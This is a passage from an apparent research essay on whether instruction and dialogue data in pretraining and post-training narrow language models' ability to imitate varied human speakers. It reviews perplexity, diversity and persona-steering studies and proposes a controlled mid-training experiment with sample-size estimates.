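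MAUVE compares a collection of model replies with a collection of human replies. A clustering program sorts the embedding vectors of all the replies into bins, and the score depends on how much the human and model counts in each bin differ. The score falls if the model never writes a kind of reply that people write, or if it writes a kind that people don't. A score of 1 means that the two collections are distributed identically across the bins.

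MAUVE compares collections of replies without regard to which conversation each reply belongs to. Shuffling the human replies among the conversations would leave the score at 1, although nearly every reply would then come from the wrong person. A high MAUVE score therefore shows that a model produces the right population of replies, but not that it picks the right speaker for each context.

The most direct measure is fidelity to particular people or groups, meaning how well the model predicts real individuals' words or choices when given some of their earlier behaviour or a description of them.

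### Base and tuned models in five kinds of conversation

Kang and colleagues applied the first two measures to five collections of conversations. One contains Reddit threads, and two others, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, are logs of people using chatbots. In MultiWOZ, one person plays a customer who wants to book a restaurant or find an attraction, and another plays the clerk. In DialOp, one person helps another plan a trip. The models had to write the next turn of a human speaker, which in the chatbot logs meant the user. Each model wrote eight continuations per context, for 1,024 contexts from each of the three largest collections, 807 from MultiWOZ and 306 from DialOp.

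The table shows the results on Reddit. In each cell, the first figure is for the base checkpoint and the second is for its post-trained version. The Vendi score, the effective number of distinct texts, can be at most 8.

| Model | Perplexity on people's comments | Perplexity on its own comments | Vendi score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 6.4 → 4.8 | 0.97 → 0.69 |
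| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 6.2 → 5.1 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 | 6.5 → 4.4 | 0.96 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 6.4 → 4.1 | 0.97 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 | 6.5 → 3.5 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 6.3 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 |

Models predicted Reddit comments less well after post-training in every pair, but the size of the decline varied widely. Mistral's tuned model did about as well as the much smaller Llama base checkpoint, while the perplexity of the smaller Qwen3 model rose ninefold. This is a stage comparison, although Kang and colleagues call the pairs matched. The prompts also differed, which may explain some of the gap. The base checkpoints continued a plain transcript that ended with the speaker's name, while the tuned models were instructed to write as the user.

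The base checkpoints' own samples only roughly matched human text in perplexity. On Reddit, the samples had 1.2 to 1.6 times the perplexity of people's comments. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that base models are too uncertain, so some of the variety in the eight continuations may just be odd text. Each context also had only one human reply, so we don't know what Vendi score replies from eight people would have received.

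In DialOp, people and models played travellers who each had a private list of wishes. The tuned models failed to imitate an ordinary person, who doesn't list every wish in one turn. They expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per turn on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. When the assistant opened one conversation by asking how the traveller was, the person and the base model both just said they were well, but the tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

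Post-training sometimes brought models closer to human behavior. For MultiWOZ, Kang and colleagues compared how often people and models did things such as give information, make requests and say thanks. Both tuned Qwen2.5 models came closer to the human pattern than their base checkpoints, while post-training moved Llama and Mistral further from it.

Kang and colleagues report that both kinds of model also have trouble "unknowing" things, so it is hard to make them write as someone with little education or fail at a problem realistically. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. A base model's range is therefore incomplete even when dialogue data plays no part.

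### Do Qwen's base models fit people less well?

The Qwen team used model-written instructions in Qwen3's pretraining, so Qwen's base checkpoints are a natural place to check whether such data narrows a base model's range. The next table gives the base checkpoints' perplexity on the human turns in all five collections.

| Base checkpoint | Reddit | DialOp | MultiWOZ | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
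| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The two smaller Qwen checkpoints have higher perplexity than the Llama checkpoint of similar size on Reddit (by 9 to 11 per cent) and DialOp (by 3 to 4 per cent), but lower perplexity on the other three collections (by 4 to 13 per cent). Mistral has no Qwen counterpart of the same size, but its lead over Qwen3 14B is also largest on Reddit, at 19 per cent, followed by 8 per cent on DialOp and at most 5 per cent elsewhere.

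Qwen's base checkpoints are relatively weak at predicting forum comments and relatively strong at predicting what people type to chatbots. A corpus with more dialogue data and less forum text would produce this pattern. Dialogue data includes the user's turns as well as the assistant's, so it can teach a model to write as a chatbot's user, a kind of author that barely existed before 2022. The MAUVE scores on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat are consistent with this: the Qwen checkpoints scored between 0.95 and 0.97, while Llama's scored 0.86 and 0.82.

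This comparison is between model families, however, and other explanations are just as good. Llama's developers may have used more Reddit text. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat are public, so some of the conversations may have been in Qwen's training data. Qwen's high MAUVE scores on both chatbot collections are also not unique, since Mistral scored as high. The developers also tokenize text differently, so perplexities are only roughly comparable between families, though that alone would not easily explain why the order reverses from one collection to another.

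Comparing Qwen models with each other avoids most of the problems caused by differences in tokenization. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, perplexity on human turns fell or stayed level in nine of the ten comparisons between models of similar size. The exception was the 14-billion-parameter models on Reddit, where it rose by 3 per cent. If Qwen3 was trained on more instruction data than Qwen2.5, then either the extra data did no general harm to the model's fit to human speakers, or other improvements outweighed the harm.

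One odd result does look like narrowing. On DialOp, all four Qwen base checkpoints gave their own text a lower perplexity (8.1 to 10.9) than people's text (11.9 to 12.9), while Llama and Mistral did the opposite. The Qwen pattern is a mild form of one typical of tuned models. The DialOp prompt also resembles a chat with instructions, since it lists goals and then gives turns labelled "User" and "Assistant". But the Qwen checkpoints' eight continuations were about as varied as the others', with Vendi scores of about 6.3, compared with 6.5 for Llama and 6.4 for Mistral. The perplexity averages also pool all tokens, so a few long outputs that copied from the list of goals could have lowered them. The result is only a lead for further study, because it comes from one sample for each of 306 contexts.

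### Predicting individual people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether models predict what people choose, rather than how they talk. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string of letters is an English word and another if it isn't. The researchers measured each model's loss on the person's actual responses.

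Models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted people's behavior less accurately after post-training in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the decline with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The decline averaged 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect, so the harm is consistent but small. The decline was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning, where people rely on habits and shortcuts that developers train an assistant to avoid.

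Post-training made the models' answers less random and also changed which answers were most probable. If it had only made the models more certain, their most probable answers would have stayed the same and matched people's answers as often as before, but they matched less often.

The trend across generations is more informative about dialogue data. Qwen's base checkpoints became better at predicting people with each generation from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, although the later ones were presumably trained on more model-written text. The gap between base and instruction-tuned versions grew over the same period.

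| Generation | Loss of fit from instruction tuning (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The gap between the base and post-trained versions grew eightfold. If instruction data had been turning the base checkpoints into assistants, the gap should have shrunk, because the two versions would have become more alike. The trend does not rule out some narrowing of the base checkpoints' range, since heavier post-training could have widened the gap even as the base checkpoints moved a little towards the assistant. Better data and longer training could also have hidden some narrowing. Still, newer Qwen base checkpoints have so far modelled human choices at least as well as older ones.

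These transcripts provide little evidence about the default persona or about how much context a model needs. A long session full of one person's earlier choices gives the model a lot of information about whom to imitate, and it looks nothing like the start of a chat. If the mixture argument is right, dialogue data should do the least harm in sessions like these.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether describing the participant improves prediction. They began each transcript with a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where these were available. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 in Cohen's d, and was about as small for base models as for tuned ones. It stayed small even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

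This result could mean that models cannot imitate an individual from a description, or that the description adds little because the person's choices in the transcript already provide most of the useful information. Kang and colleagues' point about the nurse also applies, because a handful of traits fits too many people to predict any one of them. In any case, a change in a model's tone when it is told that the speaker is 70 does not show that it can imitate 70-year-olds.

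### The assistant's human ancestors

Researchers can look for characters inside the network as well as in the text it writes. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can treat a direction in the space of these lists as representing a trait. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model generates text, to strengthen or weaken the trait.

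Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a chat model's default character from all the others. They had instruction-tuned models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, teenager, ghost and swarm, and averaged the activations to get one vector for each role. The assistant axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the roles.

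Steering the tuned models away from the assistant persona showed how much of a model's range a strong default can hide. When asked to be an economist and say where it came from, Qwen3 32B answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Fine-tuning had evidently not removed the model's ability to imitate a human economist, but an ordinary prompt no longer elicited it. With stronger steering, two of the three models began to produce mystical, theatrical prose.

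Lu and colleagues then applied the same axis to two base checkpoints, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Base models don't take instructions, so the researchers wrote sentence openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" and generated 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and more people who called themselves friendly or kind. Religious and spiritual purposes became much rarer. The researchers conclude that the assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters already in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

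If a base model represents the assistant as similar to therapists and consultants, training on assistant text may first make it more likely to imitate helpful professionals and less likely to imitate hermits and preachers. The model could then seem entirely human but imitate a narrower range of authors by default, and a test that checks only whether it calls itself an AI would miss the change.

The sentence openings favour human speakers, since people write "My job is to" far more often than chatbots do. The researchers also took the axis from tuned models, so the test shows what that direction does in a base model but not what the base model's own main divisions are. They came closer to identifying those divisions in Gemma 2, where they ran the tuned model's role-played answers through the base checkpoint and found almost the same main dimensions of variation. But this shows only that the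 base checkpoint distinguishes the characters when it reads their answers, and it may not be able to write all of them.

The unsteered completions would make a simple measure of the default persona. Someone could give a base model the same sentence openings just before and just after mid-training, label several hundred completions, and see whether the share of helpful professionals had grown.

### Many chatbots in one base model

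A base model can also imitate a wide range of chatbots. In an informal experiment, someone gave the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 a single line announcing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, none of which existed when the model was trained. The model wrote 50 completions for each name at temperature 1.

Many of the outputs were incoherent, and a few turned into stories or research papers. The rest contained very different characters. One chatbot explained how a pendulum works. Another said that it had no feelings, as ChatGPT used to. A third, in a conversation set in 2017, said that it was conscious, and a fourth behaved like a film villain's minion. So even explicitly prompting this model for an AI assistant does not fix the assistant's personality.

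In some completions, however, the human's lines also read like a chatbot's, and the two speakers trade compliments. If this is common, the narrowing in chat-like contexts affects how the model writes the human as well as the assistant. The transcripts can only suggest this, because the experimenter picked them by hand with help from other chatbots and gave no counts.

### Mid-training on human behaviour

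Mid-training can have the opposite effect. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of about 10 billion tokens from 62 public collections of human behaviour, including film dialogue, court hearings, online arguments, tutoring sessions and psychology experiments. They continued training Qwen3 base checkpoints on it. As a control, they trained the 4-billion-parameter checkpoint the same way on Step-3.5-Flash-SFT, a general assistant dataset with questions and answers, multi-turn chats and tool use.

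Because of the control, this is one of the few experiments that add a known amount of assistant data to a base checkpoint and then test how well the model predicts what people write. The table gives perplexity on held-out human turns.

| Kind of test | Base checkpoint | After assistant data | After human behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 14.1 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Social skills | 17.5 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
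| Reasoning about other minds | 8.1 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Role-play and tutoring | 8.6 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Judgments and preferences | 24.1 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Overall | 12.0 | 9.2 | 5.3 |

Surprisingly, training only on assistant data made the model better at predicting people in every category (middle column). Human behaviour data helped far more, as one would expect when the test turns come from the same collections.

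Much of this improvement probably comes from familiarity with the format. The test items are laid out as conversations that open with a description of the speaker, and many of the items on judgments and preferences ask for a rating or a choice. The judgments and preferences category improved most, from 24.1 to 7.4, while ordinary conversation and role-play improved by only about a tenth. Training on any text in this layout might have had a similar effect. The experiment had no control trained on another 10 billion tokens of web text, so it does not show how the assistant data affected the model's range apart from teaching it the layout.

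The model's average fit to human text improved, but its default writing style became that of an assistant. Zhou and colleagues report that their generic-instruction baseline, presumably this control, wrote replies about twice as long as people's, with frequent headings, bullet points and openers such as "Of course!".

Training on human behaviour brought the model's style much closer to people's. Its median reply was 18 words long, compared with 23 for people and 116 for a tuned Qwen3 model of the same size. It used markdown formatting in 1.6 per cent of replies, compared with 2.9 per cent for people and 22.8 per cent for the tuned model. It also used dashes, bullet points and stock chatbot phrases less often than people did. The researchers generated these replies by always taking the most probable token, which removes uncommon habits from any model's output, so these lower figures don't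 necessarily mean that the model had lost those habits.

Other results suggest that learning to imitate one kind of speaker doesn't stop a model from learning others, as the mixture argument predicts. Zhou and colleagues trained separate versions of the 0.6-billion-parameter checkpoint on each of the five categories. Each version was best in its own category, and its perplexity in the others was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times higher than that category's specialist. A single version trained on all five came close to the specialist in each. Even a very small model could therefore learn all these kinds of behaviour, as long as its training data included them.

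Training can also reduce how much context a model needs to imitate a speaker. For collections that did not describe their speakers, a language model wrote a description of the person's role, goal and style from the first 60 per cent of each conversation. When the researchers left all descriptions out of training but supplied them in the test, perplexity rose by 13 per cent overall and by 25 per cent on role-play. Descriptions had only a tiny effect in Binz and colleagues' experiments, but the two results do not conflict, because a stated goal, unlike a participant's age or nationality, gives information about the conversation itself.

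Further training also seems able to recover range that post-training has hidden or damaged. The tuned version of Qwen3 4B started with a perplexity of 19.9 on human turns, much worse than the base checkpoint's 12.0. After the same training on human behaviour, the tuned version reached 5.9 and the base checkpoint reached 5.3. If post-training had erased most human speakers, 10 billion tokens of training would probably not have brought the two models so close together. The test covers only the kinds of speaker in the new corpus, so it cannot show whether other authors, such as the sailor, came back too.

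Benchmark scores would have ranked the starting points in the opposite order. On Zhou and colleagues' set of 23 human-simulation tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base checkpoint averaged 26.9 and the tuned version 48.3, although the base checkpoint predicted human turns better. Many of the tasks are multiple-choice questions or require following instructions, and base models do badly at both, however many kinds of author they can imitate. A high score can therefore reflect the ability to follow instructions more than the ability to imitate people.

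The researchers also varied the mix of human behaviour data and assistant data for the 4-billion-parameter model, keeping the number of training steps fixed, which makes this a matched comparison of the amount of dialogue data. More assistant data always worsened the model's fit to human behaviour, but the size of the effect varied widely. With 10 per cent assistant data, the loss on human behaviour rose by only 0.013 per token, equivalent to about 1 per cent in perplexity, while the loss on assistant data fell by 0.13. Going from 10 to 30 per cent raised the loss on human behaviour by about as much as it lowered the loss on assistant data. Going from half to all assistant data raised the loss on human behaviour by 27 times as much as it lowered the loss on assistant data.

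A small share of assistant data therefore did little harm, while removing all human speech did a great deal, as the mixture formula predicts for average loss. The sweep included no ordinary web text, and some of its human behaviour data came from chatbot logs, so its figures measure the effect of replacing one kind of conversation with another, not of adding assistant data to a base model's usual mix of web pages, code and books.

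## Separating dialogue data from other late changes in training

If a released base checkpoint gives less varied answers than an earlier checkpoint from the same run, dialogue data is only one possible cause. Between the two checkpoints, developers have usually also lowered the learning rate, filtered web pages more strictly, raised the share of maths and code, added model-written prose and trained on many more tokens. Any of these changes might narrow the model's output.

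### How the other changes could narrow a model

At a high learning rate, each batch of text changes the weights a lot, which adds random error to the model's probabilities. Annealing lowers the learning rate and so reduces this error. Cao and colleagues attributed some of the variety in base models' long samples to accumulated errors, so annealing could make samples more alike just by preventing mistakes. Longer training could also make answers to factual questions more alike, since a model that has learned an answer stops producing several wrong ones.

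Filtering can reduce variety too. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compared ordinary training with several methods of keeping unwanted content, such as toxic text and personal information, out of a model's output. One method filtered the training text. Another, conditional training, kept all the text but labelled it as good or bad. Measured by the entropy of the words in 2,048 samples from each model, conditional training lowered diversity and filtering did so to some degree, although no method made it collapse. The methods changed which text the models learned to produce, but they didn't turn any of it into dialogue.

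A filter can also favour web pages that resemble an assistant's answers. Developers often train a classifier on examples of good text and keep the pages it scores highest. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 pretraining corpora, one of them filtered with a classifier trained on a pre-release version of the Tülu 3 assistant data. A model trained on such a corpus might pick up some of an assistant's manner from pages that people wrote, even if the developers added no dialogue.

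Thinking traces are particularly hard to separate from dialogue. Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains more thinking traces than instruction data, and training on them could make a model's answers less varied even when it doesn't reason first. Karouzos and colleagues tested this in Olmo 3's Think models by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered at once. Accuracy on hard problems fell sharply, but the answers were only slightly more varied. On stories, post-training had lowered the mean pairwise distance by 0.34, and removing the reasoning raised it by only 0.046. The loss of variety was therefore mostly in the weights. If mid-training on thinking traces has a similar but weaker effect, a researcher could easily mistake it for an effect of instruction data.

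Developers may also combine several runs into one model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three runs of the last 50 billion tokens of training for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The runs started from the same point but used the data in different orders, and the developers averaged the resulting weights. A comparison of the released model with an earlier checkpoint would include any effect of this averaging.

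Family comparisons have all these problems and others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much these problems distort benchmark scores. They compared 56 base models, adjusting for training compute. Models trained after November 2023, around the time developers began reporting instruction data and similar material in pretraining, scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, both gaps shrank to about half a point. Fine-tuning only the older models produced gaps of 9 and 22 points, close to the original ones.

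Fine-tuning every model equally makes accuracy comparisons fairer because it gives all of them the practice that some already had. It would not work for comparing diversity, since fine-tuning on answers makes a model's outputs less varied and could hide the difference the researcher wants to measure.

Their results on prompt format are more useful here. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the test compared the probabilities of possible continuations. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models did much better. The effect of training therefore depended on the format. Dialogue data might likewise narrow the range of answers only for chat-like prompts, so a test that used a single format could miss it.

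### Trinity Large before and after annealing

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a pair of checkpoints from Arcee AI's Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. The company released both the finished base model and TrueBase, a checkpoint from partway through pretraining. In its announcement, *Trinity Large*, it claims that most base models were trained on some instruction data and that TrueBase was trained on none.

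| | TrueBase | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Learning rate | Not yet lowered | Lowered to a tenth of its peak, then a twentieth |
| Data | First phase only | All three phases, with more maths, code and science in the later ones |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | Extended to about 512,000 tokens |
| Instruction data | None, according to Arcee | Some in the context-extension data |

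Arcee's announcement gives the lengths of the three phases as 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, while the ratio in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* implies that the first phase lasted about 11 trillion. TrueBase comes from the first phase in both accounts. Before the third phase, Arcee also changed how it mixed documents into batches, so that long documents would not dominate several batches in a row.

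The table's last row conflicts with the model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, which lists "Instruction data: None". According to the technical report, the roughly 117 billion tokens of context-extension data included FLAN and other instruction-style data on maths and code. The report is probably right. The card is also inconsistent about context length. It lists an extended length of 512,000 tokens in one place and no extension beyond 8,192 in another, so some entries may be left over from TrueBase's card.

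Arcee has not published what share of the context-extension data is instructions. The whole dataset equals only 0.7 per cent of the 17 trillion pretraining tokens, but the model was trained on it at the very end.

TrueBase may also have been trained on dialogue data, if question-and-answer pairs count. Trinity's data includes 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, some of it in the form of questions and answers. The developers describe every phase as the same mixture with different proportions of maths and code, so TrueBase was presumably trained on some of this text. If rephrased text made up the same share of TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens as of the full 20-trillion-token mix, it came to about 3.2 trillion tokens. If a tenth of that was questions and answers, that would be over 300 billion tokens, about 50 times the instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. The tenth is a guess,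 but even a much smaller share would be a lot of text. The comparison therefore seems to be between a model trained on some dialogue data and one trained on more, and several other things changed too.

Arcee has published benchmark scores for both checkpoints. The TrueBase scores below come from the model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | TrueBase | Base |
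|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 48.2 | 65.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard exam questions | 51.6 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 80.4 | 91.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 81.0 | 83.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.5 | 80.8 |

The largest gains are on maths and hard exam questions. Scores on the last three tests changed little, and the small fall on WinoGrande is within the margin of error. Training on more maths and code could produce this pattern without any instruction data. TrueBase also handled a question-and-answer format well when the prompt contained examples. With five examples, it scored 78.5 per cent on MMLU whether the test compared the probabilities of the options or required the model to write its answer.

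No published study appears to have measured the diversity or calibration of Base and TrueBase. Comparing them would be informative even though they differ in many other ways. If Base were as varied as TrueBase both with and without an assistant cue, that would suggest the late changes did not reduce diversity, unless some cancelled each other out. If Base were less varied only with the cue, dialogue data would be a likelier cause than annealing, which should affect every kind of prompt. But worked maths solutions could produce the same pattern, because they also tend to follow questions.

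### Checkpoints from within Olmo 3's training

Olmo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of base training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 checkpoints from pretraining, 12 from mid-training and 9 from the long-text stage. The earliest mid-training checkpoint comes after 1,000 of about 47,600 steps. By then the model had seen about 2 billion tokens of the new mix, including perhaps 130 million tokens of instruction data.

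The learning rate should be less of a problem here than in the Trinity pair. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining ended with the learning rate at about a tenth of its peak, so the last pretraining checkpoint had already gone through most of a normal decay. But mid-training has its own learning-rate schedule, and any jump in the rate when it begins could affect the samples.

The speed of a change would hint at its cause. If variety dropped within the first 2 billion tokens and then levelled off, the new data would be a more likely cause than a gradual gain in knowledge. A slow decline over all 100 billion tokens would fit longer training or a falling learning rate better. Neither pattern would show which part of the data was responsible, since instructions, thinking traces, maths and code are all added together. Sampling from these checkpoints would therefore measure the effect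 of mid-training as a whole, which is still unknown.

A similar test of calibration would need only a few more checkpoints than researchers have already examined. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested both sizes of Olmo 3 at points between 10 and 100 per cent of pretraining, stopping just before mid-training.

Their method also controls for question difficulty when comparing checkpoints. A later checkpoint knows more, but confidence can look accurate at both checkpoints simply because it is high on easy questions and low on hard ones. Wang and colleagues therefore selected questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. A question's difficulty is the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain why only one was right.

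They scored confidence by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. For Marin 8B, another open model, confidence was the probability the model gave its own answer. The AUC was 0.886 on all questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but only 0.760 on those where the checkpoints differed, so the overall score overstates how well confidence tracked changes in the model's knowledge. If mid-training teaches a model new facts, a calibration test should report the questions whose answers changed separately.

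### Small models trained with and without Flan

A matched comparison of diversity would not require new training. The DataDecide suite contains 1,050 models, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. It covers 25 corpora, with 14 model sizes and three random seeds for each. A seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. One corpus is Dolma 1.7, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, and another is the same collection without its Flan instruction data. Researchers could sample from both sets of models and attribute any consistent difference to Flan or to the text that replaced it.

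Other versions of Dolma 1.7 leave out Reddit or code. Removing any source changes a model slightly, so an effect of Flan would be more informative if it were larger than the effect of removing Reddit or code. The suite could also show whether filters make models more like assistants. Two of its corpora keep the top 10 per cent of pages from the same web collection, one using an existing quality filter and the other the filter trained on Tülu 3 data.

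Magnusson and colleagues built the suite to test how well small experiments predict which corpus is best for a larger model. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, which do not measure how varied the models' samples are. The models are also small, and Flan does not resemble modern chatbot transcripts. Flan is part of the general pretraining corpus, whereas Olmo 3's instruction data comes late in training. Even if models with and without Flan produced equally varied samples, late training on chatbot transcripts could still narrow a base model's output.

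### Controlled mid-training experiments

Existing controlled experiments on mid-training measured other things. Along with the FLAN mix, Liu and colleagues tested code, maths, filtered web pages and KnowledgeQA, a mix of general knowledge and dialogue. They used the same architecture, total number of tokens and learning-rate schedule throughout, so annealing can't explain the differences between their models. The table shows how much each mix changed the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on held-out web text, relative to a model trained only on web text. Each column is for a different dataset used to fine-tune the models before the loss was measured.

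| Added data | Python | GSM8K | LIMA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 5% | +0.008 | +0.001 | 0.000 | −0.009 |
| KnowledgeQA, 20% | +0.029 | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| Filtered web pages, 20% | +0.031 | +0.003 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Maths, 12% | −0.018 | −0.116 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Code, 20% | −0.005 | +0.024 | +0.030 | +0.044 |

The largest changes came from maths and code, and filtered web pages had about the same effect as KnowledgeQA. It would therefore probably be wrong to attribute every change in a mid-trained model to its dialogue data, at least for average loss. The mixes are not equivalent, though, because FLAN had the smallest share, and code entered after about a tenth of the training run, maths after a third and the others after two thirds.

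Liu and colleagues also varied the share of code and the point at which it entered training. High shares worked well when code was introduced early, but lower shares worked better when it was introduced late. If dialogue data behaves similarly, a result for 5 per cent dialogue throughout training may not hold for 5 per cent at the end. The researchers did not measure diversity or calibration, and the Olmo 3 team did not report either when it compared mid-training with and without instruction data and thinking traces.

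### A decisive experiment

To isolate the effect of dialogue data, researchers could take one checkpoint from before the learning rate falls and continue training it on different data mixes. OLMo 2's developers showed that such branching is practical by training three final runs from one checkpoint, although they used the same data in each.

The mixes would contain 0, 1, 5 or 20 per cent dialogue, with ordinary web text making up the rest. Each of the three non-zero shares would also have a control mix, with the same dialogue content rewritten as prose. For example, a question and answer about preventing rust would become a short article on the subject. The same language model should write both versions, at about the same length, so that they share vocabulary and style and displace the same amount of web text. Training each of the seven mixes with and without annealing would take 14 runs.

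Experiments have to include runs with and without annealing because annealing may change how strongly dialogue data affects the model. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the learning-rate schedule changed the effect of curated data in this way. Without the unannealed runs, researchers could not tell whether dialogue data has an effect in general or only when combined with annealing.

Each model would then answer the same open-ended prompts with and without an assistant cue, at temperature 1 and without top-p sampling. Each possible cause would lead to different results.

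| Cause of narrowing | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Annealing | All annealed models are less varied, even with no dialogue |
| Content or style of the model-written text | Dialogue and prose versions narrow the output by similar amounts |
| Dialogue format, in chat-like contexts only | The dialogue version is narrower than the prose version, mainly with the cue |
| Dialogue format, spreading to other contexts | The dialogue version is narrower even without the cue |

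The prose control separates the format of a dialogue from its content, but not from its author. If the dialogue and prose versions narrowed the output equally, the cause might be the language model's style, the choice of topics or the loss of web text. Further runs with dialogues written by people would help distinguish these possibilities. The same 14 models could also be given the calibration and persona tests that other researchers have used on base models.

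The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If both models answer the same prompts, the analysis can use the difference between their scores on each prompt. The required number is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/d)²,

where d is the average difference to be detected and s is the standard deviation of the differences across prompts. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d (80 per cent power). Suppose d is 0.02 in mean pairwise distance and s is 0.08. Then n is 7.84 × 16, or about 125 prompts.

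The difference of 0.02 and the standard deviation are both assumptions. The difference is about 6 per cent of the distance of 0.32 that Karouzos and colleagues measured for Olmo 3's base checkpoint. No published experiment provides the standard deviation, so researchers would need to estimate it in a pilot study. If it were 0.16, they would need about 500 prompts.

Testing whether the cue increases the effect of dialogue also takes more prompts, because it compares the effect with the cue to the effect without it. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and the same size, the variance doubles and the test needs twice as many prompts, about 250. With 16 samples per prompt both with and without the cue, each model would produce 8,000 samples.

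More prompts can't make up for having only one training run per mix. Two models trained on the same mix with different seeds will differ somewhat in average variety, and this difference remains however many prompts they answer. With k independent runs per mix, the standard error of the measured difference is

√(s²/n + 2r²/k),

where r is the standard deviation of average variety between runs. If r is 0.01, which is also an assumption, the standard error with one run per mix can't fall below 0.014, even with unlimited prompts. For 80 per cent power at a difference of 0.02, it has to be about 0.007. With 500 prompts, that takes about six runs per mix.

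Starting both models from the same checkpoint and using the same data order as far as possible should reduce r, so fewer runs might be enough. But if all the runs start from one checkpoint, the result might apply only to that checkpoint. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that how post-trained DataDecide models behaved on individual prompts depended more on the pretraining run than on the corpus. Magnusson and colleagues likewise found that benchmark accuracy varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for their largest models.

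The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute by the standards of language-model training. If each run used 20 billion tokens, the 14 runs would use 280 billion. Ettinger and colleagues report a speed of 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At that speed, one set of runs would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, and six sets would take 60,000. A single pretraining run of the model took over 200,000 GPU-hours at the same speed. An experiment with 1-billion-parameter models would need much less compute, and DataDecide already provides three separately pretrained models of that size for every corpus, including the version of Dolma without Flan.

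## What narrowing would mean for research that treats models as simulators

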